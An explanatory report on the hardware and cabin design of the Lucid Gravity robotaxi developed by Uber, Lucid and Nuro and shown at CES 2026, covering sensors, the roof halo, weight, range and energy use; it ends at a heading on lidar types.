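# Hardware and cabin design of the Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi shown at CES 2026

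## What was shown at CES 2026 and who builds what

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates without a human driver on board. Three American companies, Uber, Lucid and Nuro, are making one from the Lucid Gravity, an electric sport utility vehicle (SUV) that Lucid already sells to private buyers. Lucid is a carmaker with factories in Arizona and Saudi Arabia. Nuro, founded in 2016, develops self-driving technology and has run driverless delivery vehicles. Uber owns the ride-hailing app that people will use to book the robotaxi. The companies announced their partnership in July 2025 and unveiled the vehicle on 5 January 2026 at CES, an annual electronics trade show in Las Vegas.

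On 24 November 2026, the partners announced that they had begun testing the robotaxi on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with no human supervisor on board, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) reports that the planned public launch has moved from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 and that employees will ride first.

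### The vehicle in Las Vegas

Uber, Lucid and Nuro showed the robotaxi during CES at the chipmaker Nvidia's showcase in the Fontainebleau hotel, from the afternoon of 5 January until 8 January. It was recognisably a Lucid Gravity, with a low module above the roof that the companies call the halo. The halo holds sensors and lights, and the body of the car holds more sensors. The car has room for up to six riders and their luggage, and riders can use screens to set the climate and music, follow the route and ask for help. Lucid (2026) gave these details in a press release on behalf of all three companies. Lucid also described the vehicle there as the industry's most luxurious robotaxi, but the companies offered no measure to support this claim.

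In Electrek's *Lucid, Uber, and Nuro unveil production-intent Gravity robotaxi with road testing underway* (2026), Scooter Doll wrote that the large halo was impossible to miss, compared its low profile to a cargo rack and called the integration of Nuro's technology sleek. Gizmodo's *Uber's Not Done With Self-Driving Cars Just Yet* rated the design less futuristic than Tesla's Cybercab concept or the robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox, which has no steering wheel. The Gravity robotaxi does have one, and the photograph that accompanied the November test announcement shows it with a normal dashboard and an empty driver's seat. Most of what is distinctive about the design follows from Uber, Lucid and Nuro's choice to adapt a car that was already on sale rather than design one from scratch, as Zoox did.

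The robotaxi has three types of sensor. Cameras capture colour and shape, which the system needs to tell a red signal from a green one or to read a sign. However, a single camera image does not directly measure distance, and cameras work poorly in the dark or when facing a low sun.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and either timing the reflection or comparing it with the outgoing light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional map of points around the car. Many older robotaxis have a large spinning lidar on the roof. The Gravity robotaxi uses solid-state lidar, which scans without a large spinning assembly and therefore fits more easily into a slim housing.

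Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. Its picture is coarser than a lidar's, but radio waves pass through fog and rain far better than laser light does, and the shift in their frequency on return shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Because the three types of sensor fail in different circumstances, a car that carries all of them is less likely to lose track of its surroundings altogether.

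### Level 4

The companies describe the robotaxi as a Level 4 vehicle on the 0-to-5 scale that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, uses to grade driving automation. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate together, but the person in the driver's seat must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the system does the driving and the person may look away, but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop, so nobody on board has to be fit, willing or licensed to drive.

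A Level 4 system has to drive without human help only within stated conditions, including the roads, speeds, weather and places it is designed for. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. Outside them, it may not drive at all. The partners do not claim Level 5, which would mean the system could drive anywhere a person could. The Level 4 label specifies who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. Two Level 4 vehicles can also differ enormously in usefulness, since one may cover a few suburban streets in dry weather and another a whole metropolitan area at night.

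### Who builds what

Nuro's page for the programme gives a slightly simplified summary of the arrangement: "Built by Lucid, Driven by Nuro", with rides available only on Uber.

Lucid supplies the vehicle, the Gravity, including its body, battery, motors, brakes, steering and electrical system. It also does part of the conversion. When Lucid, Nuro and Uber announced the programme in July 2025, they said Lucid would fit the self-driving hardware on its own assembly line, and Nuro says this work is done at Lucid's factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. Fitting the hardware during assembly avoids shipping a finished Gravity to a second workshop and partly dismantling it.

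Nuro supplies the self-driving system, called the Nuro Driver, which consists of software, sensors and computers. The software goes into each car after assembly, when Uber commissions the car for service. Nuro also leads the testing and the preparation of the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the robotaxi will operate safely. In July 2025, its chief executive, Jiajun Zhu, pointed to five years of driverless deployments in several American cities and states. That record is relevant, but Nuro built much of its reputation with small delivery vehicles that carried no occupants and so never had to let someone out at a busy kerb or reassure a passenger after a hard stop.

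Uber designed what riders see and touch in the cabin, and it provides the customers. At the time of the July 2025 announcement, its platform averaged 34 million trips a day in 70 countries. Uber is also an investor in Lucid and Nuro. It planned to put several hundred million dollars into the two companies, and Electrek reported Lucid's share as $300 million.

The robotaxi's main computer is based on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor, an in-vehicle computer for the heavy real-time calculation that self-driving software requires. Nvidia is a supplier, not one of the three partners that made the announcement, although it is also among Nuro's backers.

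Several news reports from the show overstated Uber's part by calling the vehicle Uber's design. The January press release credits Uber with the cabin experience and does not say which company designed the halo, the most conspicuous addition to the car. The companies' roles overlap in the halo, so a change that suits one can easily create work for the other two. It carries sensors that feed Nuro's software, displays the initials of a customer who booked through Uber, and has to sit on a Lucid roof without leaking, rattling or reducing range too much.

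### Who owns the fleet

Uber or its outside fleet partners will own and operate the robotaxis, whereas drivers in Uber's usual business bring and pay for their own cars. This makes Lucid a manufacturer selling to a fleet customer. Uber has licensed the Nuro Driver for the robotaxis. Riders will be able to book them only through Uber, while Tesla, Waymo and Zoox offer rides through their own apps.

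According to S&P Global (2026), owning vehicles protects Uber against a shortage of them and lets it influence their design. But it also requires a lot of money up front, whereas the traditional service could grow simply by signing up more drivers. Kothari gives the starting price of the consumer Gravity as $81,750, even before any self-driving equipment, and notes that Lucid has not disclosed what the robotaxi version costs.

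Ownership also affects the hardware. A private car can sit idle for most of the day at little cost, but a robotaxi under repair earns nothing while its owner keeps paying for it. Lucid (2026) wrote in February that it had wanted to limit potential points of failure when considering what to modify, because of fleet maintenance and downtime. An owner with thousands of identical cars also benefits if mechanics can reach each added part.

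The fleet sizes reported so far are only plans. The July 2025 target was 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles over six years, in dozens of markets. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (2026) later gave a figure of up to 35,000 vehicles with Nuro's technology, within a plan for 100,000 driverless vehicles in the United States. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one counts vehicles from any manufacturer that use Nuro's system, not just Lucid's.

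### What a production-intent vehicle can prove

The companies called the vehicle in Las Vegas "production intent", a carmaking term for a vehicle that follows the design a company plans to manufacture, down to the shape and fit of the parts. The company can still change that design before production begins. Carmakers usually build several kinds of vehicle before they sell a new model. These include concept cars, which illustrate an idea and may barely run, and engineering prototypes, which carry equipment that engineers want to test, often in a form that nobody would sell.

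The display was reasonably good evidence of what the partners planned to build, because firms that hope to build thousands of vehicles have little reason to show the public a roof or seat count they don't plan to use. In January 2026, the partners were ready to commit publicly to the position of the halo, sensors in the body, a cabin for six riders and Nvidia's computer.

The CES display was weak evidence that the robotaxi worked, because a parked car cannot show how its sensors perform in heavy rain, how its screens hold up after a year of passengers or what happens when a computer fails at speed. Uber also released film of the robotaxi driving around Las Vegas, which shows that it ran but not how well it could drive itself. The road tests then under way in the Bay Area used more than 100 engineering prototypes rather than the production-intent vehicle, each with a trained safety operator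 in the driver's seat who could take over. Results from those prototypes apply to the production-intent vehicle only to the extent that the two share equipment.

Lucid expected to start production in Arizona later in 2026 "pending final validation", meaning tests to confirm that the finished design worked in its intended conditions. Engadget's *Uber reveals the design of its robotaxi at CES 2026* (2026) warned that the version to reach the streets might differ from the one on show. According to Kothari, the test vehicles in the November driverless tests had hardware and software upgrades over those in the previous phase. Any detail known only from the January display is therefore best read as the design at that date.

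### What the design has to do

A human taxi driver does many jobs besides steering. In a robotaxi, the vehicle must do them or the fleet's operators must do them remotely. Four of these jobs shape the hardware, and the plan to build thousands of the vehicles adds another requirement.

- It must sense the road on every side. A driver turns their head, leans forward at a blind corner and remembers the child who walked behind the car a moment ago. Fixed sensors have to cover all those directions at once, including the ground close to the bumpers, where the car's own body blocks the view from the roof.

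- It must keep control after a fault. If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still haul on the wheel. In a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel, a second system has to be there already, with its own supply of power, and has to act before the car leaves its lane.

- Its rider must be able to find it. Outside an airport or a concert there may be a row of identical white SUVs, and no driver to wave or to telephone. The lights on the halo, which can show the rider's initials, are the partners' main answer.

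- It must carry a group without a driver's help. Six people with suitcases have to get in, settle who sits in the third row, start the trip and, if one of them feels ill, stop it. They will do so without training and sometimes without being sober.

- Lucid must be able to manufacture it in numbers. Spread evenly, 20,000 vehicles in six years comes to about 3,300 a year, or 64 a week. A skilled team can fit sensors by hand to a hundred prototypes and adjust each one until it works. At 64 a week the parts have to fit first time, and every sensor has to end up pointing where the software expects it to point.

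These demands conflict. More sensors improve the view but add parts that can fail, and a second steering or braking system adds cost to each of the 20,000 cars. The partners kept the problem manageable by starting with a vehicle that Lucid already knew how to build and changing as little of it as they could.

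## What is kept from the consumer Gravity and what is changed

The robotaxi has the same structure as the Gravity that Lucid sells to private buyers, but the partners have changed what goes onto and into it. According to Lucid's *Compromise Nothing* (2026), the halo attaches to the existing roof-rack mounting points, and the frame is unchanged. Lucid therefore avoids the cost of redesigning the body, and much of the Gravity's existing crash testing should still apply.

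In the table, "published" means Lucid, Nuro or Uber has stated the fact, "photograph" means an official picture shows it, and "inferred" means it follows from other known facts.

| Feature | Consumer Gravity | Robotaxi | Basis for the robotaxi entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | SUV, 198 inches long and 65 inches high | Same frame, with the halo on the roof-rack mounts | Published; overall height undisclosed |
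| Seats | Five, or up to seven with a third row | Up to six riders | Published |
| Driver's controls | Steering wheel, pedals and driver's seat | All three remain | Photograph for the wheel and seat; inferred for the pedals |
| Driving sensors | 23 or 34 sensors and cameras, for Level 2 assistance | Nuro's cameras, solid-state lidar and radar, for Level 4 | Published |
| Computing | Driver-assistance computers | Self-driving computer based on DRIVE AGX Thor | Published |
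| Exterior displays | None for passengers | Lights on the halo that show initials and trip status | Published |
| Rider screens | 34-inch front display and a rear console screen | Same front display with Uber's interface, plus a rear touchscreen | Published; photograph for the rear screen's position |
| Range | Up to 337 or 450 miles, depending on trim | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Weight | About 5,900 lb for the Grand Touring trim | Probably heavier than an equivalent consumer car | Inferred; figure undisclosed |
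| Price | From $81,750 | Unknown | Undisclosed |

### Cabin fittings and weight

Lucid has fixed the cup-holder trays in place, secured the armrests and simplified the centre console. It says these changes are meant to help the cabin withstand thousands of rides, not to save money. That is plausible, because a taxi that made 20 trips a day would make 7,300 a year, and any lid or hinge within riders' reach would get far more use than in a family car. The consumer Gravity's armrests also contain storage compartments, where a rider could leave a phone or food with no driver to notice.

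Lucid's 2025 owner's manual limits the load on the consumer Gravity's roof to 176 lb (80 kg) while driving. If that limit also applies to the robotaxi, the roof-mounted halo and everything in it can weigh no more than that. The companies have not published the halo's weight, and Lucid could test and approve a higher limit for its own equipment.

The manual also limits the loaded weight of the whole vehicle to 7,320 lb (3,320 kg), and its worked examples allow 1,168 lb for people and cargo. Six riders at the manual's standard 150 lb each, with a 40 lb suitcase apiece, would weigh 1,140 lb, leaving 28 lb for Nuro's equipment. That figure is probably too low for some versions. EVKX's *Lucid Gravity Grand Touring specifications*, an entry in a database of electric cars, gives an empty weight of 5,904 lb, which would leave 276 lb after the same riders and luggage, though the weight of the third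 row of seats must also be subtracted from that. A full robotaxi may therefore need a higher weight rating, a lighter battery or a limit on luggage. The companies have not said which, if any, they chose.

### The consumer Gravity by trim

Lucid sells the Gravity mainly in two trims, the Touring and the more expensive Grand Touring. Both are 198 inches (5.04 metres) long, 87 inches (2.22 metres) wide with the mirrors extended and 65 inches (1.66 metres) high, with 119 inches (3.04 metres) between the front and rear axles. The biggest difference between them is the battery, whose capacity is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour.

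| Specification | Touring | Grand Touring |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price, 2027 model | $81,750 | $100,750 |
| Battery capacity | 89 kWh | 123 kWh |
| Official US range estimate | Up to 337 miles | Up to 450 miles |
| Maximum fast-charging power | 300 kW | 400 kW |
| Time to add 200 miles | 15 minutes | Under 11 minutes |
| Power | 560 horsepower | 828 horsepower |

The prices come from *2027 Lucid Gravity Specs, Features & Options* by Kelley Blue Book, an American car-pricing guide. The Touring's battery, range and charging figures come from Lucid's announcement of the model, which put the starting price at $79,900. The $1,850 difference from the Kelley Blue Book price is about the size of a delivery charge. The Grand Touring's range and charging time come from the press release for the 2026 model (Lucid, 2025), and its battery capacity comes from Edmunds, a car-review publication.

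The official 450-mile estimate applies to a Grand Touring with two rows and five seats, on 20-inch front and 21-inch rear wheels, according to the footnotes to Lucid's model comparison. Edmunds got 400 miles from a Grand Touring in its own range test. The robotaxi differs from the five-seat car in that it has room for six riders and carries a halo and a set of computers. The partners have not said which battery it has. As Kothari noted in November 2026, Lucid has not disclosed how the extra weight affects range, so neither trim's figure can be used for the robotaxi.

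### What space, range and charging are worth to a fleet

The Gravity's large cabin lets one vehicle take a family to the airport that might otherwise need two saloon cars. The extra space makes no difference to a lone commuter, who pays for one seat while the fleet moves nearly three tonnes of car. It is therefore worth most if Uber can send the Gravity to groups and charge them for the extra room.

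A longer range lets a robotaxi work longer between charges and, more importantly, gives its operator more choice about when to charge it. If a robotaxi averages 15 mph, including time spent at traffic lights and waiting, it covers 180 miles in a 12-hour day, well within the consumer Touring's range. In 20 hours it covers 300 miles, which a Touring might just manage in mild weather and a Grand Touring should manage more comfortably. A car with charge to spare can work through the evening rush and recharge at 3 a.m., when few people want a ride.

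Fast charging reduces the value of a bigger battery, because a short stop can make up the difference. It also keeps more cars in service. If each of 100 taxis needs 15 minutes a day at a charger instead of an hour, the fleet gains 75 vehicle-hours a day, equivalent to about six more taxis on 12-hour shifts. Each charger can also serve four times as many cars. However, the quoted times require powerful chargers. According to Edmunds, the Touring's maximum charging rate falls from 300 kW to 225 kW on Tesla's network, so Uber or its fleet partners would need powerful enough chargers at their depots to get the full benefit.

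At consumer list prices, the Grand Touring, which has the larger battery, costs $19,000 more than the Touring, or $380 million more across 20,000 cars. A fleet buyer would presumably negotiate, and its cars would also need the self-driving equipment, so the real sums will differ. Still, the larger battery doesn't seem an obvious purchase for city work.

Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, has conceded that the Gravity is not an obvious choice for a robotaxi because of its cost, InsideEVs reported. Lucid's planned midsize vehicle, at about $50,000, may have more potential.

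### Sensors for a driver who is paying attention

The consumer Gravity already has many sensors for DreamDrive 2, Lucid's driver-assistance system, which can steer within a lane, keep a distance from the car ahead and help with parking. The basic version, Premium, has 23 sensors, including six cameras. The optional Pro version has 34, including 14 cameras and a forward-facing lidar, and lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must keep watching the road.

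Washabaugh's *A Force to Be Reckoned With*, an Nvidia article from when Lucid first announced the Gravity, listed 32 sensors, two fewer than the current Pro version has. They were 14 cameras, one lidar, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound and mostly help with parking. Nvidia's *Driving on Air* gives the same numbers for Lucid's Air saloon, so the list seems to describe the system Lucid then fitted to the Air. Lucid does not give separate counts of radar and ultrasonic sensors for the current versions, although the 17 non-camera sensors in Premium would fit the old count of five and 12.

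These totals are little help in judging whether a car can drive itself. At least one of the cameras is behind the steering wheel and tracks a driver's eyes, so it has no use when the driver's seat is empty. Ultrasonic sensors cannot detect a cyclist half a street away. The partners have not said whether the robotaxi keeps Lucid's sensors alongside Nuro's, or whether the Nuro Driver uses any of Lucid's.

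The more important difference is that the consumer Gravity relies on a driver to handle what its system can't. Lucid warns that dirt on a sensor, glare or a lost network connection may make Drive Assist, the lane-steering feature, unavailable, in which case the car alerts the driver to take over. Its automatic lane-change feature works only on highways, and the manual still requires the driver to check that the way is clear. A blind spot in the sensors is tolerable in such a system because the driver can look for themselves. A taxi in Palo Alto has to pull out from the kerb, turn left across oncoming traffic and notice a child between parked cars without a driver supervising it.

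The driver is also the consumer car's main backup. According to the manual, if the driver lets go of the wheel while using the hands-on version of Drive Assist, a warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input. At 30 seconds the car sounds an alarm and pulses the brakes. From 33 seconds it slows to a stop in its lane, switches on the hazard lights and unlocks the doors. The manual calls this an emergency procedure, notes that stopping in a lane is illegal in many areas and warns that a stationary car in traffic can be a hazard.

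A Level 4 car has to handle its own failures, so it cannot spend half a minute trying to get someone's attention. According to Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026), the Gravity's designers included backup steering and braking from the earliest stages, which gives Nuro a better starting point than most cars would.

The requirement is stricter for a large fleet. If a fault interrupted automated driving once every 1,000 miles, a private owner might take over a few times a year and think little of it. In a fleet of 20,000 robotaxis, each covering 180 miles a day, the same fault would occur 3,600 times a day.

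### The steering wheel, pedals and driver's seat

The pedals almost certainly remain, though the November photograph of the steering wheel and empty driver's seat that GeekRadar reproduced does not confirm this. The safety operators in the earlier tests needed a brake pedal in case they had to stop the car, and it would make little sense to remove the pedals afterwards but keep the wheel.

Testing is one reason to keep the controls, and it will continue after the service opens. Nuro may want to put a safety operator back in the car when it enters a new city or tries a major software update, and the controls let it use the same vehicles for this.

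Somebody also has to move the car when the software cannot. A mechanic may need to drive it into a service bay, or a police officer may want it out of a junction. Much of the consumer manual's guidance on moving the car assumes a driver. To prepare the car for a flatbed truck from the touchscreen, someone has to hold down the brake pedal. The car may shift itself into park if it detects that the driver has left, and towing it with any wheel on the ground can damage the motors and gearing. Lucid could write new software for all of these cases, but a steering wheel and pedals solve most of them without extra design work. Tesla's Cybercab has neither, and CBT News, a publication for car dealers, pointed out that this leaves no manual fallback if Tesla's self-driving software is unavailable.

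Safety rules are another reason to keep the consumer car's controls and displays. New cars sold in the United States must meet federal standards, parts of which assume a human driver. A recall affecting the consumer Gravity shows how specific these standards can be. Lucid's *Important Safety Recall*, a notice to owners of some 2025 and 2026 cars, reports that the reversing-camera image might not appear on the driver's screen, which breached the federal standard on rear visibility. The remedy was a software update. A self-driving system doesn't need that image on a screen, but a robotaxi that keeps the consumer car's controls and displays can rely on much of the work Lucid has already done to meet the standards. A maker that removes them must show compliance another way or seek an exemption.

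Keeping the driver's controls takes up one of the best seats in the car. The consumer Gravity can seat seven, so losing the driver's seat would explain the robotaxi's six-rider capacity, though the companies have not published a seating plan that confirms this. Removing the dashboard and steering column would also let designers turn the front seats around or leave the floor clear for luggage. But that redesign would require new airbags, new crash tests and a different interior, and most trips would leave the extra seat empty.

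Leaving a steering wheel within a passenger's reach also carries some risk. The partners have not said whether the wheel and pedals still respond to a person during a driverless ride. On balance, keeping them suits a first fleet of adapted cars. The case for keeping them would weaken if the robotaxis rarely needed a person to recover them and regulators wrote rules for vehicles without drivers.

### The energy cost of the added equipment

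The sensors and computers draw power from the same battery that moves the car. The partners have not published how much, but an assumed load of 1 kilowatt for 12 hours a day would use 12 kWh. That is about 10% of the Grand Touring's 123 kWh battery, or 44 miles of the consumer car's official 450-mile range. In the Touring, which has a smaller battery, the same 12 kWh is 13% of capacity, but the loss is still about 45 miles because the two trims travel a similar distance per kilowatt-hour.

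A Grand Touring that adds 200 miles in 11 minutes takes in about 5 kWh a minute, so it could replace the day's 12 kWh of computing energy in under two and a half minutes.

The computers use more energy per mile in slow traffic, because each mile takes longer. The consumer Grand Touring averages about 273 watt-hours per mile. A 1 kW load adds about 15 watt-hours per mile at 65 mph, but 67 at 15 mph, which is nearly a quarter of that average. A robotaxi also uses energy while it waits at the kerb with its system running.

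Air resistance works the other way. The drag force on a car is

F = ½ρCAv²

where ρ is the density of the air, C is the drag coefficient (a measure of how easily a shape passes through air), A is the frontal area and v is the speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the force, and with it the energy that drag takes from each mile. Lucid worked hard to keep C low. SAE International (2023) reported a target below 0.24, and EVKX lists the production Grand Touring at 0.24. A halo on the roof disturbs the airflow and adds some frontal area.

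The partners have published no drag figure for the robotaxi. If the halo increased drag by 10%, and the Gravity's frontal area is about 2.8 square metres, the robotaxi would use around 15 more watt-hours per mile at 65 mph, as much as the assumed computing load. At 15 mph, the increase would be less than one watt-hour per mile. The extra drag would therefore matter mainly for robotaxis that spend most of their time on highways, such as those on airport routes.

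Extra weight increases energy use mainly through rolling resistance and repeated acceleration. An extra 100 kg, also an assumed figure, would add roughly 4 watt-hours per mile in rolling resistance on ordinary tyres. Accelerating that mass to 30 mph takes another 2.5 watt-hours each time, though the motors recover part of it when they slow the car.

Under these assumptions, the 180-mile city day uses about 62 kWh: 49 for driving at the consumer car's average consumption, 12 for the computers and about 1 for the halo and the extra weight on the tyres. That is half of the Grand Touring's battery or about 70% of the Touring's. Heating and cooling could change the total more than the halo does, because a taxi opens its doors at every stop. Nearly all the power the computers draw also turns into heat, which the car must remove in hot weather.

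## Placing cameras, lidar and radar in the halo and body

How well the robotaxi detects its surroundings depends on the limits of its cameras, lidar and radar and on where they are mounted. Lucid designed the Gravity for a human driver who looks out through the windows, so the partners had to find places on the car's exterior where fixed sensors could cover the whole road, including the strip of ground beside the doors.

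### What each type of sensor misses

A camera image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to estimate it from the apparent size of a familiar object, from how the scene shifts as the car moves, or from the difference between two cameras' views. All three methods become less accurate for objects farther away.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it can work in the dark. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a lidar that could measure the size and distance of objects more than 300 metres away, both facing a bright sun and on moonless nights. But lidar measurements are much sparser than a camera's pixels. At an assumed spacing of 0.1 degrees, neighbouring measurements land 35 cm apart at 200 metres, so each row hits a person 50 cm wide only once or twice. Black surfaces also return little of the light, glass lets much of it through, and fog scatters it.

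Radar cannot distinguish between types of vehicle, according to NVIDIA's *How Does a Self-Driving Car See?*. Its picture is coarse because its beam is wide. An antenna of width D has a beam about λ/D radians wide, where λ is the wavelength. Car radars commonly work at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm, so an antenna 10 cm wide has a beam of about 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees. At 100 metres, that beam is 3.9 metres across, so two cyclists riding side by side merge into one reflection.

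To separate objects a metre apart at that distance, a radar would need an antenna about 39 cm wide. Imaging radar achieves similar resolution in a smaller housing by combining the signals of many small antennas. If some antennas sit above others, the radar can also estimate height, which helps it distinguish a bridge over the road from a lorry stopped beneath it. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, claims that its imaging radar produces precise three-dimensional images in rain, dense fog and snow.

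When a cyclist in dark clothes crosses an unlit road at night, the camera may pick up little more than a reflector. Radar detects an object, but because the cyclist is moving across the car's path rather than towards the car, the frequency shift is much like that of a parked car. Lidar works without street lighting or movement, so it can supply the cyclist's outline and position.

### The halo and the sensors in the body

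In *Check out the halo on this robotaxi from Uber and Lucid*, Hawkins (2026) says the halo sits a couple of inches (about 5 cm) above the roof, whereas Waymo's sensor array is flush with the roof. A band of lights runs around the halo, with displays at the front and sides. The halo also contains several lidar units and other sensors, according to Gear Crushers' *Lucid Will Put Its Driverless Uber Robotaxi Tech Into Your Next EV*, which draws on a briefing by Lucid's design chief, Derek Jenkins.

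The remaining sensors are in the body. Hardeep Singh, Lucid's chief engineer for rideshare products, and the Nuro team followed a rule that these sensors must all look like part of the original design. Lucid put some in the rear spoiler, blended others into the fenders (the panels around the wheels) and matched their colour to the car's.

The partners have not said which type of sensor is in each place. A fender faces sideways, so it would suit a short-range lidar, a side camera or a radar to detect cross-traffic. The spoiler is high enough to give a camera or lidar a rear view over following cars. Photographs aren't enough to identify every sensor, because a radar can work hidden behind a plastic bumper, whereas cameras and lidar need a clear window.

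The CES announcement listed cameras, lidar and radar but not how many of each. Trade publications such as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International repeated the list. Three months later, The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* listed the same three types. The partners have still not published sensor counts or named the suppliers.

Some competitors have been more open. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Awan (2026), in *RoboSense lidars selected for WeRide and Geely’s Robotaxi GXR*, named the supplier and lidar models for a Chinese robotaxi. If outsiders knew how many sensors the Gravity robotaxi has, and each one's position and angle of view, they could check whether the car could lose one sensor and still cover every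 direction. The count alone would not show how well the car sees.

### The sensors Nuro described in June 2025

The best guide to the missing details is the sensor architecture that Nuro (2025) introduced on 18 June 2025, a month before the partners announced their programme. In *Nuro Driver’s next-gen sensor architecture revealed*, Awan (2025) reported that Nuro designed it for many kinds of vehicle, from private cars with driver assistance to robotaxis and delivery vehicles. The architecture replaced a raised arch with a lower, smaller arrangement and used sensors that suppliers already made for the car industry. Because it was a general design, the Gravity may not have every part of it.

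| Part of the 2025 architecture | Purpose | Status on the Gravity robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-long-range camera, 30-degree view | Very small objects far ahead | Cameras confirmed, this type not |
| Long-range and short-range cameras | Colours and lane markings | Cameras confirmed, these types not |
| Traffic-light camera | Signals | Cameras confirmed, this type not |
| Long-range and short-range solid-state lidar | Precise distance and depth | Solid-state lidar confirmed, ranges not |
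| Long-range imaging radar | Small, distant objects, even in bad weather | Radar confirmed, imaging type likely |
| Additional radar | Height, speed and cross-traffic | Radar confirmed, this type not |
| Microphone | Emergency sirens | Likely |
| Inertial measurement unit | The car's own acceleration and rotation | Very likely |

The robotaxi probably has imaging radar, since Nuro's *Autonomous driving for all roads and rides* lists it among the company's current sensors. The evidence for a microphone is indirect. In its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers the Gravity in Texas, Nuro instructs police to use lights and sounds to signal a vehicle to pull over.

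The inertial measurement unit lets the software track the car's movement between camera images and correct for the jolt of a speed bump. Nuro's unit is rated ASIL-D, the strictest of the four grades in the car industry's main standard for electronic safety. The grade reflects how rigorously the supplier has guarded against dangerous faults, not how precisely the unit measures.

The cameras record brightness in 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The extra levels help them keep detail in both the shadows and the sky, for instance as the car leaves a tunnel. The cameras also reduce LED flicker. Many LED signals switch on and off faster than a person can notice, so a camera with a very short exposure can record a green light as unlit.

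### Why the cameras need different lenses

A camera with a horizontal angle of view θ takes in a width

W = 2D tan(θ/2)

at distance D. At 200 metres, a 30-degree view spans about 107 metres and a 120-degree view about 693 metres. Nuro has not published the resolution of its cameras, but suppose that both images are 3,840 pixels wide. Each pixel then covers 2.8 cm in the narrow view and 18 cm in the wide one. A person 50 cm wide fills about 18 pixels in the first and only 3 in the second. Eighteen pixels can suggest a body with legs, while three might be a person, a post or a bin.

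The wide camera would not get its 18 pixels until the person was 31 metres away. At 45 mph, the Gravity's top speed without a safety operator under Nuro's Texas plan, the car covers that distance in a second and a half. With firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 40 metres to stop, not counting the computer's reaction time. The narrow camera would leave ample room to stop at 45 mph, and also at 70 mph, where braking takes about 98 metres.

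Covering the full circle around the car would take at least twelve cameras with 30-degree lenses, but only three with 120-degree lenses. It therefore makes sense to use narrow cameras where seeing far ahead matters most and wide ones for the kerb, the doors and the next lane.

A sharper image sensor makes this choice easier. Waymo (2026) uses 17-megapixel sensors and says they let it see around the vehicle with fewer cameras than it would need with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors. An image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has 8.3 megapixels. A 17-megapixel image of the same shape would put about 26 pixels across the person in the narrow view instead of 18, but the computer would have about twice as many pixels to process from each camera.

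### What the roof hides

A roof is a good place to look over traffic and a poor one from which to see the ground beside the car. Suppose a sensor is at height H, set back a distance d from a roof edge at height h. Its line of sight past the edge falls by H − h over the distance d. By similar triangles, the sensor first sees the ground at a horizontal distance of

dH / (H − h)

The consumer Gravity's height gives h = 1.66 metres. The partners have not published the sensors' positions, so those used here are assumed. With H at 1.90 metres, the nearest ground visible to a sensor 70 cm in from the edge is 5.5 metres away. For a sensor 10 cm in, the distance is 0.8 metres.

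The inner sensor would detect the top of a one-metre-tall child from 2.6 metres away, but it would miss something lower, such as a kerb, a dropped bag or someone who had fallen beside the door. This is a reason to place sensors around the rim of the halo rather than cluster them in the middle.

Even sensors on the rim cannot see the ground close to the car, because the body sticks out below the roof. If the front edge of the bonnet is 1 metre high and 2 metres ahead of a sensor at the front of the halo, the same formula puts the first visible ground 4.2 metres from the sensor, or 2.2 metres ahead of the bonnet. A dog half a metre tall, standing a metre in front of the car, would be hidden from that sensor.

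Body sensors fill these gaps because they can look outwards from below the edges of the roof and bonnet. A sensor in a front fender would also be ahead of where a driver sits, so the car could see along the crossing road at a blind junction without pushing its nose out as far. The robotaxi still needs the halo sensors because a parked van, or even a low wall, can block sensors mounted low on the body.

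### A raised halo or a flush one

The 5 cm gap under the halo modestly improves the view. Without it, the sensors in the example would be at 1.85 metres rather than 1.90, and the nearest ground visible to the one 70 cm from the edge would be at 6.8 metres instead of 5.5. Moving that sensor out to the rim brings the nearest visible ground almost 5 metres closer, so the width of the halo matters more than the gap.

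The partners have not explained why they left the gap between the module and the roof. The most likely reason is that the module uses the roof-rack mounts, which normally hold a load clear of the roof. A flush module would have to follow the curve of the Gravity's roof closely and seal against it to avoid trapping water.

The gap probably adds some drag, because air flows under the halo as well as over it, but this matters little at city speeds. Cleaning may be a bigger problem. Rain can drain through the gap, but leaves and packed snow can get stuck there, and 5 cm leaves little room for a hand. Brushes in an automatic car wash might also catch on the module.

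A separate module looks better for repairs. If technicians can unbolt the halo and plug in a spare, the car can return to service while they repair the old one. Whether they can depends on how many cables and cooling pipes connect the halo to the car, which the partners have not published. A flush module could offer the same advantage if Lucid made it removable.

The lights help other road users and waiting riders notice the raised halo, but it still looks like an addition. Lucid's plans suggest that it prefers hidden sensors in the long term. According to Gear Crushers, company officials said they had designed the coming midsize models from the start to conceal the cameras, radar and lidar required for higher levels of automation. The Gravity was already in production, so a raised halo on existing mounts was a sensible compromise.

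### Solid-state or spinning lidar

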